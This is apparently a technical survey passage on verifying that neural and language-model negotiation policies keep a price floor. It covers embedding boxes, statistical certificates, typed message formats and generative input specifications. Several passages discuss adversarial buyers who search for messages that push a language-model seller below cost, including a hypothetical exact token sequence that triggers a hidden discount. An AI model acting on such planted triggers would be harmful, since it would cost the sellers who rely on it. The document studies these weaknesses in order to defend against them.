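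Flood and colleagues searched for weaknesses in much the same way. They started from a recorded attack on a database and allowed only changes that an attacker could make: delaying packets, making them larger, or switching on harmless flags. They widened the limits until the verifier found a version that the detector missed. Delays worked best, and flags alone never worked. A seller could use the same procedure to test whether a policy is more sensitive to the size or timing of bids. However, the verifier must keep linked inputs consistent with each other. In a follow-up paper, *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual methods alter a detector's inputs without following the rules of real traffic.

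Coverage of past deals is also more useful in a closed market, where past behaviour is a better guide than in a public web shop. For example, two firms might trade the same machine part every week under a contract that fixes the quantity and the price range. The seller knows who the buyer is, the inputs hardly change from week to week, and a buyer caught exploiting a fault could lose the contract. However, the buyer also gets 52 chances a year to experiment, and a small gain each week would look like ordinary haggling.

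If the market allows few enough possible inputs, the seller may not need balls around recorded negotiations. With 20 permitted prices and 10 rounds, there are only 4,000 combinations of previous bid, latest bid and round, and the seller can run the policy on every one.

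## Negotiation in text: token sequences and sentence embeddings

Once buyers write messages and the policy reads them, the seller can no longer check every input one by one.

### Tokens and embeddings

Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, come from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of sequences of exactly 100 tokens (a short paragraph) is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹

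A computer running the policy on a billion messages a second since the Big Bang would have processed about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. Leaving out gibberish wouldn't help much, because even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ messages would remain.

Records of past messages don't solve the problem either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study repeated negotiations in which each move combines a structured proposal with a free-form message. They point out that exact moves rarely repeat, so an agent can't learn an opponent's habits by counting moves. For the same reason, the next message a seller receives from a buyer will almost never match one already on record.

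Verifiers normally avoid listing inputs by working with a continuous region. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A language model has an embedding for each token in its vocabulary, so it turns a 100-token message into 100 such lists. The seller could draw a box around all 50,000 token embeddings and let every position in the message take any value in that box. This set contains every 100-token message, so a proof over it would cover them all.

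The box also contains points that correspond to no text, because only 50,000 points at each position correspond to tokens. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of "12" and "13" does not represent 12.5. It is like the yes/no field with the value 0.97, except that a message has thousands of such coordinates. Training on real tokens does not ensure that a network holds its price at these points, so the verifier would probably find a spurious counterexample or fail to reach an answer. Size is another obstacle, because language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the verification competition.

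Text also makes it hard to say what a bid is. A buyer can offer $12,300 by writing "12.3k", "twelve three" or "two hundred under your minimum". A buyer can also mention $12,300 without offering it. "Would you take $12,300 if I paid today?" is a hypothetical, and "Your colleague said $12,300" quotes somebody else's offer. A condition such as "the latest bid is at least $11,500" therefore applies to text only after a person or program has identified the bids. If the seller's policy writes text, its asks are also hard to identify, because "I might manage $12,300 for a friend" may or may not be an ask.

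### Boxes around sentences

Some models produce a single embedding for a whole sentence instead of one per token, and sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tested how well regions of such embeddings can represent sets of sentences. They used an easier task than bargaining, in which a classifier had to recognise messages that a chatbot should handle with care.

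The study used two datasets, one with 6,800 questions, half of which ask in some form whether the user is talking to a robot, and one with 2,917 questions, 1,417 of them medical. An embedding model with 22 million parameters processed each sentence, and the classifier received 30 numbers per sentence. The classifier had layers of 128 and 2 units and labelled about 94 percent of test sentences correctly in both datasets. The verifier checked only the classifier, not the embedding model.

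The declared set was a collection of boxes, one for each sentence that should get the label "yes". In some experiments each box was a cube of fixed radius around the sentence's embedding. In others, Casadio and colleagues built the box from rewordings:

1. Take a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variants automatically, for example by deleting a word, repeating one, swapping two, or changing the tense of a verb.
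3. Compute the embeddings of the original and its variants.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all of these points, after rotating the axes to fit the data more closely.

They judged each collection of boxes by two measures:

verifiability = (boxes in which the verifier proves that every point gets the right label) / (all boxes)

generalisability = (new sentences whose embeddings lie in at least one box) / (all new sentences)

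The table gives the results for the classifier with ordinary training. Marabou, a complete verifier, proves more than ERAN, which is incomplete.

| Boxes | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, cubes of radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, word-level rewordings | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
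| Medical questions, cubes of radius 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical questions, cubes of radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions, whole-sentence rewordings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes pass verification because they contain almost no sentences except the one at the centre. In the medical data, 989 of them together contained 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Larger cubes contain many more sentences but usually fail. Casadio and colleagues call this the trade-off between verifiability and generalisability.

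Boxes built from rewordings did better than the larger cubes on both measures. For the robot questions, the two kinds of box had nearly the same average volume, so the improvement came from the boxes' shape. A cube extends equally far in all 30 directions, whereas rewording a sentence moves its embedding much further in some directions than in others.

Together, the word-level boxes filled about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the volume of the box around the training sentences but contained nearly half of the new sentences. A region's volume is therefore a poor guide to how many sentences it contains.

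The last column of the table overstates how well the boxes work. The "new" sentences are rewordings of the same sentences the boxes were built around, and some were produced by the same word-level changes. The figures therefore don't show how many questions written from scratch by other people would fall inside. They also count sentences in boxes that failed verification. Marabou had verified fewer than one in eight of the boxes that held 47.67 percent of the new robot questions.

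### Training for larger verified regions

Casadio and colleagues then trained classifiers to be robust inside the boxes by searching each box for the point that the classifier handled worst and training on that point. For the robot questions, the share of word-level boxes that Marabou could verify rose from 11.69 to 45.12 percent. For the medical questions, the share of whole-sentence boxes it could verify rose from 61.57 to 82.24 percent. Another verifier, α,β-CROWN, verified 88.41 percent of the same medical boxes for the same network, so some boxes that Marabou left unverified were safe.

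Simply adding rewordings to the training data lowered the share of verified medical boxes to 38.22 percent. When Casadio and colleagues grouped sentences into clusters and drew one box around each, no classifier, even with robust training, passed verification on more than 6 percent of the boxes.

A final experiment mixed several kinds of rewording, including some by the chatbot Vicuna, and counted only sentences inside verified boxes. The best classifiers reached 70.6 percent for medical questions and 21.65 percent for robot questions. Larger embedding models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, scored lower.

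Part of the gain from robust training may come from classifiers answering "yes" more often. On the robot questions, the best classifier missed 1 percent of the questions it should have caught, down from 9 percent, but 15 percent of its "yes" answers were wrong, up from 4 percent. A classifier that always answered "yes" would pass all of these checks, because the boxes surround only sentences for which "yes" is correct.

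A box can also contain sentences from the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues define the *embedding error* as the share of boxes that contain at least one such sentence. It was zero for the medical questions and at most 0.09 percent, or 3 boxes in 3,400, for the robot questions. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", which a program had produced from "Are you a chump?"

The embedding error doesn't count rewordings that change a sentence's meaning, because it includes only sentences that started out in the other class. A box built around such a rewording contains a sentence from the wrong class. Two people checked a sample of 50 rewordings that Vicuna wrote for the robot dataset. One thought 10 had the wrong label and the other thought 12 did, although they often disagreed about individual sentences.

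### One box for every message

Misplaced sentences matter less for a seller with a price threshold than for a classifier. A classifier has to treat "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a chump?" differently, but the seller's policy must stay above $12,500 whether the buyer writes "I'll pay $12,300" or "I'd never pay $12,300", so a box can contain both without harm. The difficulty for the seller is that a buyer can write a message whose embedding lies outside every verified box.

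If a small policy reads the message only through its sentence embedding, the seller can cover every message without drawing boxes around sentences. Suppose the program limits each of the 30 numbers to the range from −1 to 1, and the policy is

f(t, **m**) = 0.8 − 0.3t − (w₁m₁ + … + w₃₀m₃₀)

where t is the time used, as before, and **m** is the embedding of the buyer's message. Over the whole box, the lowest ask is

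0.5 − (|w₁| + … + |w₃₀|)

The policy therefore meets the threshold of 0.4 for every possible message if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 0.1. The text can then move the ask by at most $250 in either direction.

The box contains the embedding of every message, including gibberish, so nobody has to verify the embedding model. A verifier can do the same calculation for a small network with hidden layers. However, most points in the box don't correspond to any message. A policy that gives more weight to the buyer's arguments may fail verification because of a point that no text produces, and the seller would have no practical way to tell whether this was the reason.

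This approach requires that text can affect the price only through the 30 numbers. When a language model does the bargaining itself, every token can affect the price directly.

### How often language models sell below cost

Researchers have measured how often language models break a price floor in bargaining tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to sell one product to any of three buyers. The seller knew its own cost but not the buyers' budgets, and it had seven messages to divide among them. Each message contained private reasoning, the choice of a buyer, free text for that buyer, and a typed action such as an offer of $34.99.

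The model received a reward for profit and a penalty of −1 for offering or accepting a price below cost, or for breaking the format. It went below cost in about 25 percent of negotiations at the start of training and about 0.5 percent after 12 training steps. In 256 test negotiations over unseen products, the rate was 0.0 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the same model without this training and 38.3 percent for the worst of the other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, also had a rate of 0.0 percent when set to reason at length. In a harder test with five buyers and more varied behaviour, the rate was 0.0 percent for the trained seller and 45.3 percent for the worst model.

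Some of the same researchers tested a seller with three products and three buyers. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training cut the seller's rate of rule violations from 43.3 to 1.3 percent. This rate includes formatting errors and attempts to sell to buyers who had left, so the rate of selling below cost may be lower.

By the same calculation as for TERMS-Bench, no failures in 256 negotiations would support a failure rate below about 1 in 85 against similar buyers. That bound is somewhat optimistic, because each product appeared twice. Training also gave these buyers little incentive to attack the floor. They were versions of a model trained in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where the rules stopped the seller from accepting any price below its cost. The buyers could therefore learn to push the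 price down to the seller's cost, but not below it. The 0.0 percent is good evidence that the trained seller withstands hard bargaining of that kind, but much weaker evidence about a buyer who searches for a message that makes the seller accept a price below its floor.

Such a message could be almost impossible to find by testing. Suppose a policy gives a discount of $2,000 after one exact sequence of 100 tokens and behaves perfectly otherwise. No feasible number of random tests would find that sequence. A great deal can depend on a single message. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that for every negotiating policy there is some opponent against which it earns no more than the best achievable reward divided by the number of possible messages. An opponent who agrees only after hearing one particular message could have this effect.

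The tests also check only the typed action. If a seller's typed offer is $12,900 but its free text reads "call it $12,000", the test records no violation. The text can weaken the seller's position even when the price is safe. In one negotiation from *Learning to Sell*, the trained seller refuses $40 for a video recorder and explains that this is below its cost. The buyer now knows that the cost is above $40. (It was $42.07.)

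### Statistical certificates for families of prompts

Some researchers now specify in advance which prompts a test will draw from, and with what probabilities, so that the test yields a statistical certificate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing these specifications. The user builds a graph in which, for example, the points are questions and lines join related ones. A program then picks a random path through the graph and inserts the questions along it into text templates to form a conversation.

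The tool runs the language model on independent samples, counts how often it behaves as required, and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95 percent confidence that a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt can produce different answers, so for this test the researchers added a second tool that bounds the probability of a bad answer to each prompt.

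The input set here is a probability distribution over prompts. A seller might write a small grammar:

I can pay ⟨price⟩ [if you include ⟨extra⟩] [because ⟨reason⟩]

The square brackets mark optional parts. With whole-dollar prices from $0 to $20,000, five extras and four reasons, the grammar produces 20,001 × 6 × 5 = 600,030 messages. If the model keeps to its threshold on 30,000 random messages from this set, the seller can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of them.

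That could still leave dozens of messages that work. Even if only one did, a sample of 30,000 would miss it about 95 percent of the time. The certificate would be correct, but like the coverage of past sales, it sets no limit once a buyer picks the messages.

With so few messages, the seller could run the model on all of them. If the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, this would be a proof for negotiations in which the buyer sends a single message. But two messages in a row give 3.6 × 10¹¹ combinations. The check also doesn't cover sentences outside the grammar, which could still reach the model unless the program blocks them.

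Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees available for real language models, because exact verification does not scale to them, loses too much precision, and needs access to parameters that companies often keep secret. They also regard isolated failures as inevitable in such a large input space. If they are right, a language model alone can't guarantee a seller an absolute price floor.

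*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) covers every message, because its input set contains all token sequences of any length. This is the achievable reading of "all". The aim is an upper limit on the probability that a system answers outside its permitted subject, even when an adversary writes the prompt. The method rejects unsuitable answers, so it requires no description of what people might ask. However, a limit on the probability of an off-subject answer is weaker than a proof that one never occurs, and a system that sells cars can stay on that subject and still sell one too cheaply.

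### Typed messages

The seller can make the input set much smaller by using a policy that reads only the typed action in a buyer's message, which is an offer, an acceptance or an exit. Buyers' messages include a typed action in both tests of trained sellers. If a buyer can offer any whole-dollar price from $0 to $20,000, there are 20,003 possible actions. Verifying a small network on a single message then takes three queries: one for the whole range of prices, one for an acceptance and one for an exit. For longer negotiations, the seller can use the boxes, inequalities and induction that work for any numerical history.

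The sellers in those tests did not gain this advantage, because they read the buyer's free text as well as the typed action. The format made the sellers' prices easy to check but did not limit what buyers could tell them.

A typed format can keep some of what buyers want to express. The grammar's extras and reasons could become two menus next to the price field. The menus would give 30 combinations of choices, each with a full range of prices, so 30 queries would cover what took 600,030 runs of a language model. The seller could also set a different threshold for each extra, to allow for the cost of items such as winter tyres.

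Buyers could write in their own words if a language model translated each message into the typed format. If the program passes on only well-formed translations, the policy never receives anything outside the declared set, so a proof over all typed messages holds whatever the buyer writes. The translator might still mistake "Would you take $12,300 if I paid today?" for a firm offer, and the seller might lose a sale. But the mistake could not push the ask below the threshold, because the proof covers every typed message, including mistranslations.

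The seller gives up free-text persuasion in exchange. A buyer who finds rust can choose "damage" from a menu but can't explain how bad the rust is or quote a mechanic's estimate. If the policy replies only in typed offers, it can't explain why the car is worth more than the buyer thinks.

Neither test of trained sellers included a version without free text, so we don't know how much would be lost by removing it. One published negotiation suggests the loss may sometimes be small. Over several messages, the trained seller keeps asking the list price for a baby product and adds little more than "I cannot go below $34.99". The buyer goes from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepts. But the buyers in that test had fixed budgets, so no argument could have made the product worth more to them. A person who learned that the car had new brakes might be willing to pay more for it.

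## Generative models that produce the inputs to be checked

A typed format gives the seller a complete list of possible messages, but some inputs have no such list. Nobody can write down which sequences of ten bids look like a real buyer's, or which arrays of pixels look like a photograph of a used car. If the seller has thousands of examples, a neural network can learn from them to produce new ones, and a verifier can check the policy on everything that network produces.

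The formula that turns any two numbers into a pair of rising bids is already a *generator*, but whoever wrote it had to know that bids rise. A learned generator can be trained from records of bargaining alone, which makes it attractive but also causes most of the problems below.

### How a network learns to produce examples

A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a record, such as a history of ten bids, into a small cloud of points, each described by a few numbers called latent variables. The decoder approximately rebuilds the record from a point in that cloud. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt record and clouds that differ greatly from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each variable). Afterwards, the seller can draw random points from that distribution and use the decoder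 to turn them into new histories.

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random latent points into histories, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real records. Because a GAN has no encoder, it offers no direct way to find the latent point that would produce a given real record, if there is one.

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) reports the general view that GANs produce sharper images but miss more of the variety in the data, while VAEs capture more variety but produce blurrier ones. Either fault can remove a bargaining tactic from the generated inputs. Suppose the latent variables don't distinguish between 100 buyers, of whom 99 raise their bid by $500 and one drops it by $1,500. A decoder that minimises squared error will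 give all 100 the average change, a rise of $480.

### Placing the generator before the policy

Let G be the generator and Z a box in the latent space. The statement to prove becomes

for every **z** in Z, f(G(**z**)) ≥ r

The declared set is now everything that G can produce from Z. Toledo and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that works with existing tools:

1. Train a generator on the data, independently of the network under test.
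2. Connect the generator's output to that network's input, which gives one larger network.
3. Rewrite the property so that each latent variable lies between −c and c. Any condition on the original inputs now applies to the generated ones.
4. Run an ordinary verifier on the larger network, or an attack, which searches for counterexamples but can't prove that none exist.
5. If the tool returns a latent point, run the generator on it to see the counterexample in its original form.

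A counterexample found this way is an input G(**z**) on which the policy actually breaks the threshold. It should also look more like a real input than an arbitrary point in a large box would. However, the verifier has to analyse the generator's layers as well as the policy's, and a generator of realistic images may be far larger than the network under test.

### The experiment with clothing

Toledo and colleagues tried the method on a small classifier of clothing pictures, using 20 properties. One property required the classifier to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever its top answer was "sneaker". Ten properties had this form, and the other ten dropped the condition about the top answer. They ran four attacks and three verifiers five times on each property, with and without a generator. The latent box had radius 3, so c = 3.

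The attacks returned pictures that looked like random noise without the generator, but with it, most of the counterexamples somewhat resembled boots, trousers or sandals. To measure the difference, the researchers passed each counterexample 100 times through a separate, larger VAE and compared the results with the original picture. The median similarity rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical.

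The number of counterexamples fell, though not by much. The most successful attack found 85 without the generator and 71 with it. One verifier, nnenum, also proved 25 problems with the generator, whereas no verifier had proved any without it. (There were only 20 properties, so the 25 must include repeated runs.)

The similarity score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from another autoencoder trained on the same kind of pictures. The generated counterexamples tended to score higher than real test pictures, so the score probably measures in part how easy a picture is to rebuild, and a small VAE produces simple pictures.

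The proofs are even weaker as evidence about clothing. Toledo and colleagues had to make this generator small enough for every verifier to handle, so it had two latent variables and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons. Two numbers therefore determine all 784 pixels of each picture. The 25 proofs hold only for pictures the generator can produce, which exclude most photographs of shoes and shirts.

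A larger test checked ten properties of a network that steers a drone from camera images, again with five runs each. It used only one attack because the verifiers could not handle networks of this size. The attack found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with a VAE, and two with a GAN, although the drone's network was the same each time. A seller who tried several generators and reported the one with the fewest violations could make an unsafe policy look much better than it is.

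### How much of the latent space a box holds

The normal distribution has no outer limit, but verifiers need a bounded set, so the seller has to choose c. This choice can change how many counterexamples are found. With an eight-variable generator of clothing pictures, the same attack found 25 counterexamples at radius 0.25 and 95 at radius 1.25.

One latent variable lies between −3 and 3 with probability 0.9973. For d independent variables, the probability that all of them do is 0.9973 to the power d. A ball of radius c is a different set, which contains the points whose distance from the origin is at most c. These are the shares of a standard normal distribution that each set holds:

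| Latent variables | Box of radius 3 | Box of radius 5 | Ball of radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 32 | 91.7% | 99.998% | 19.4% |
| 100 | 76.3% | 99.994% | about 10⁻¹³% |
| 512 | 25.0% | 99.97% | practically 0% |

Toledo and colleagues write that a ball of radius 5 covers 99.99994 percent of the distribution. This is correct only for a single latent variable. With 100 variables, a typical point is about 10 units from the origin, so the ball contains almost none of the distribution. The error did little harm because their tools check the surrounding box, which contains nearly all of the distribution even with 100 variables.

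With 100 variables, the box of radius 3 is too narrow, because it leaves out almost a quarter of the distribution. It is also too wide, because its corners are 30 from the origin, three times as far as a typical point. The generator has had practically no training near those corners and could produce anything there.

Even a coverage of 99.5 percent would only be the probability that a random latent point falls inside the box, not the share of real negotiations covered. The calculation does not depend on G, so a generator that had learned nothing and produced the same history from every latent point would have the same coverage.

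A more useful measure is the share of held-out records that the generator can reproduce from some point in the box, for example to within $50 per bid. This measure depends on the generator, but it describes only past buyers.

The average also hides rare tactics. Suppose one buyer in 1,000 withdraws a high bid at the deadline, and a generator with two latent variables has learned this perfectly. The latent points that produce these histories have a total probability of 0.1 percent. The box of radius 3 leaves out 0.54 percent of the latent distribution, so it could exclude every history with a withdrawn bid.

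### Probabilities instead of every latent point

Before Toledo and colleagues, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, had proposed a weaker requirement that avoids drawing a box around the whole distribution. They defined it for image classifiers. For a seller it would be

P( f(G(**z′**)) ≥ r for every **z′** within ε of **z** ) ≥ 1 − δ

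where **z** is a random latent point. The policy has to keep its price throughout a small neighbourhood of nearly every latent point, but may fail around a share δ of them. To estimate that share, the seller can draw latent points at random and run a verifier on the neighbourhood of each.

In 2019, Fijalkow and Gupta considered the full estimate impractical because it needed tens of thousands of checks, each taking between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. They estimated a simpler quantity, the share of generated digits that a classifier labels correctly. Their smallest classifier correctly labeled 99.8 percent of ordinary test images and 98.9 percent of images from a GAN trained on similar digits. When the GAN was also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, the classifier's accuracy on its images fell to 92.8 percent.

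Five people also checked the quality of 100 generated digits, a step more studies should include. They either could not identify four of the digits or judged them to be rubbish. A classifier that fails on 4 percent of generated digits might therefore be making no mistakes that a person would object to.

In another test, they trained two GANs on separate halves of a large collection of digits and got nearly the same results from both. They took this as a sign that the choice of generator matters little as long as it is reasonably good. But both halves came from the same collection. Two generators trained on separate halves of last year's sales would probably give similar results too, and both would leave out a tactic that no buyer tried last year.

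### Variations of a single example

A generator can also describe how one known input might change. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used a VAE that takes a picture and a latent point and returns an altered version of the picture. The declared set is every version the generator can make from latent points within a distance δ of the centre. This set, which they call a perturbation set, replaces the ball around a recorded input with a shape learned from data.

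With the generator for brightness changes, the verifier proved that the digit classifier kept the right label for 99 of 100 pictures at a latent radius of δ = 0.1 and for 96 at δ = 0.2. With the generator for shearing, which slants the digit, the numbers were 76 and 4. The effect of a given latent radius therefore depends on the generator.

Wu and colleagues could make as many training examples as they liked, because a program can shear any picture. The seller has no equivalent source of examples, because nobody records how the same buyer would have bargained for the same car on a more impatient day. A program that simulated this would already contain somebody's theory of how buyers behave. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is only as good as the generator's representation of real changes, and they recommend that people inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples.

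The verification has become much easier. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a learned perturbation set for sheared digits, and Ladner and colleagues report that six tools solved all 72 of its problems.

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, describe three kinds of latent set that could have bargaining equivalents:

- A **segment** joins the latent points of two examples. For a seller, these could be a patient buyer and a hurried one.
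- An **axis** varies one latent variable that training has tied to a labelled feature, such as how far the buyer lowered a bid.
- A **region** is a box around the latent point of one example.

They also list the weaknesses of placing a decoder before the network. The encoder may map examples to the wrong part of the latent space, or leave some outside the chosen set. The decoder may fail to reproduce a feature, in which case the network will appear insensitive to it during verification. Analysing both networks also takes more computation.

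To avoid the second and third, Hanspal and Lomuscio attach an invertible layer partway through the network under test and define the latent set there. The verifier then analyzes the inverse of that layer and the rest of the network. They use the decoder only to help with training and to turn counterexamples into pictures.

In one test, a classifier had to give the same answer along each of 100 segments between pictures of faces in different poses. With a fairly deep decoder in front of the classifier, the verifier proved 64 cases, found counterexamples in 29 and left 7 undecided. The proofs took 22 seconds on average. With a still larger decoder, it proved none. The new method proved between 88 and 99 cases, depending on where the extra layer was placed, and took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds for each.

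The method is faster by these numbers, but it doesn't necessarily prove the same claims, because the two methods check different sets. Hanspal and Lomuscio's set depends on the network's early layers, so retraining the network would change it. For faces, only 34 percent of the counterexamples still caused an error after the decoder turned them into pictures, although a short search nearby then found one that did in every case. For boxes around a single example, the method succeeded only up to a radius of 0.01, and in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

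Hanspal and Lomuscio did not solve the first weakness, which is the most important one for a price threshold. They say that a latent set is not guaranteed to contain all the variation it should.

### Generators with inputs that people can read

Another benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe checks a generator directly. A GAN draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the requested distance to that vehicle and four noise variables for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must prove or disprove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The two best tools each solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

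Each problem covers only small ranges of the five inputs, so the result doesn't show that tools can check such a generator over its whole latent space. It also doesn't show whether the pictures resemble a real road, since the second network could accept an unrealistic picture if the distance looked right.

A related benchmark joins an image generator to a controller that taxis an aircraft. Nine tools solved all 60 of its problems. The combined network has just four inputs. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two are latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings.

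Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object to GANs because a box of noise values corresponds to no clear range of conditions. It is hard to say, for example, what a latent variable between −0.8 and 0.8 means for the weather or the light. They train a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting. The generator receives the true values of these quantities along with each simulated camera image, and has no other source of variation. A box in its latent space therefore corresponds to a clear set of images, such as every image taken under light between two stated levels.

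Their generator reproduced unseen images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. They also improved the verification procedure. On an emergency-braking task with black-and-white images and an existing GAN, the improved procedure decided all of the starting states, while an earlier verifier had left 38 percent undecided. With colour images and the new generator, it decided over 80 percent.

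*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) goes further in the same direction by using a deterministic generator, which produces exactly one image for each state. This makes the generator easier to analyse, but the verifier can no longer check variation in lighting.

A seller could also use readable latent variables. A sales manager can check a description such as "every buyer who starts between $11,500 and $12,500 and raises the bid by at most $600 a round." Once every latent variable has such a description, though, the seller may be able to write the generator by hand.

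### Allowing for the generator's error

As Akinwande and colleagues point out, a guarantee about the generated images holds for the real system only as far as the generator is faithful. If the seller knew how far generated inputs could be from real ones, the proof could allow for it. Suppose that every real input differs from some generated one by at most η in each coordinate. The seller can then prove

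f(G(**z**) + **e**) ≥ r for every **z** in Z and every **e** with all |eₖ| ≤ η

This covers all the real inputs, including those that the generator never produces exactly.

Suppose a generator produces every history in which the latest bid is at least as high as the previous one. The small policy then keeps to its threshold if each bid is off by no more than about $417, as with balls around such records.

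The buyer who drops from $13,250 to $11,750 differs from the nearest generated history, two bids of $12,500, by $750 in each bid. A valid error bound would have to be at least $750, and with that bound the proof would correctly fail. The method works if the bound is valid, but a valid bound is hard to find. A seller whose records contain no withdrawn bids might measure an error of $50 and wrongly conclude that the policy is safe.

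Engineers have made some progress on such bounds for physical systems. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the gap between a mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator. The guarantee covers every state, including those with no data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a similar bound that holds over all states with a stated probability.

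Both bounds concern how a system moves, not the inputs a camera or a negotiator receives. Extending such a bound from sampled states to the states between them requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change. This assumption is reasonable for a pendulum, since nearby states lead to nearby motions. It is harder to justify for bargaining, because two buyers can make the same first nine bids and then act completely differently.

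*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids using a generative model, saying that the validity of such models as substitutes for the real environment "remains in question". It builds on a method from *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which bounds the errors of the component that interprets the sensor data and passes those bounds to a verifier. The bounds come from *conformal prediction*, which in its simplest form means measuring the errors on held-back examples and taking a value that, say, 95 percent of them do not exceed. The error on a new example then has about a 95 percent chance of staying below that value, provided the example comes from the same source as the old ones.

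A seller could apply this to a language model that translates free text into typed offers. If 95 percent of its price readings were within $50 of the truth, the policy would have to tolerate errors of $50. But buyers who write ambiguously on purpose do not come from the same source as last year's messages. (For a price threshold, the seller doesn't need this if the proof covers every typed offer.)

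### A generator of negotiations

No published study appears to have verified a bargaining policy through a learned generator. A small invented example shows what would probably go wrong. Suppose that no buyer in the seller's records ever lowered a bid, and that training produced this generator for the previous bid x and the latest bid y:

x = 0.4 + 0.1z₁

y = x + max(0, 0.1 + 0.05z₂)

The time t stays a free input between 0 and 1. At the centre of the latent space, the buyer raises the bid from $12,500 to $12,750, an ordinary move. With both latent variables between −3 and 3, previous bids range from $11,750 to $13,250, and the buyer either repeats the previous bid or raises it by up to $625.

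A generative model can leave out bargaining tactics. In every generated history, the latest bid y is at least the previous bid x, so the verifier proves that the small policy never asks for less than $12,750 for these histories. But the policy still asks for $12,300 when the buyer withdraws a high bid at the deadline. Widening the latent box doesn't add this tactic, because no value of z₂ makes y lower than x.

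The main query can't reveal this gap, since its result is a valid proof, but a different query can. The seller asks the verifier for a latent point at which y < x, and the verifier proves that none exists. The seller then knows that the main query's proof doesn't cover anyone who lowers a bid. A sales manager could also write a list of tactics, and the verifier could report which of them the generator can't produce, though it can't suggest tactics missing from the list.

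Widening the box to radius 5 makes the generator produce impossible histories. Previous bids now go up to 0.9, or $13,750, although the seller would have accepted any bid at or above its opening ask of $13,500. If the seller writes this rule down, the verifier can detect the problem by looking for a latent point at which x is 0.8 or more. The same kind of query works for any rule the verifier can express, such as an upper limit on bids or a minimum raise. Without the rule, the seller finds out only if the policy fails on an impossible history and somebody recognises the counterexample as spurious.

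**Discrete choices.** Like a handwritten generator, a learned one that can produce both a "no" (0) and a "yes" (1) also produces everything in between. Let d record whether the buyer has seen the car, and suppose that another policy asks for

0.5 − 0.4(d − max(0, 2d − 1))

The ask is $12,750 for both real answers, d = 0 and d = 1, but at d = 0.5 it falls to 0.3, or $12,250. The verifier will find this spurious counterexample immediately. Taking d out of the latent space and running one query with d = 0 and another with d = 1 fixes this. Smooth interpolation causes the same problem with the number of rounds, the choice of delivery, and who made the first offer.

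If the policy reads its own earlier asks, a generator trained on past sales will pair the buyers' bids with asks made by the people who used to sell the cars, which the new policy might never make. The seller could instead generate only the buyer's next bid in each round and let copies of the policy supply the asks. Each round would then add a copy of the generator and a copy of the policy. Akinwande and colleagues treat camera images in much the same way, with new latent values at every step.

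Even then, the learned generator seems to add little when the bids come through a web form. If it can produce every bid the form accepts, the seller could use a plain box of bids instead. Otherwise, a buyer can make a bid that the proof doesn't cover.

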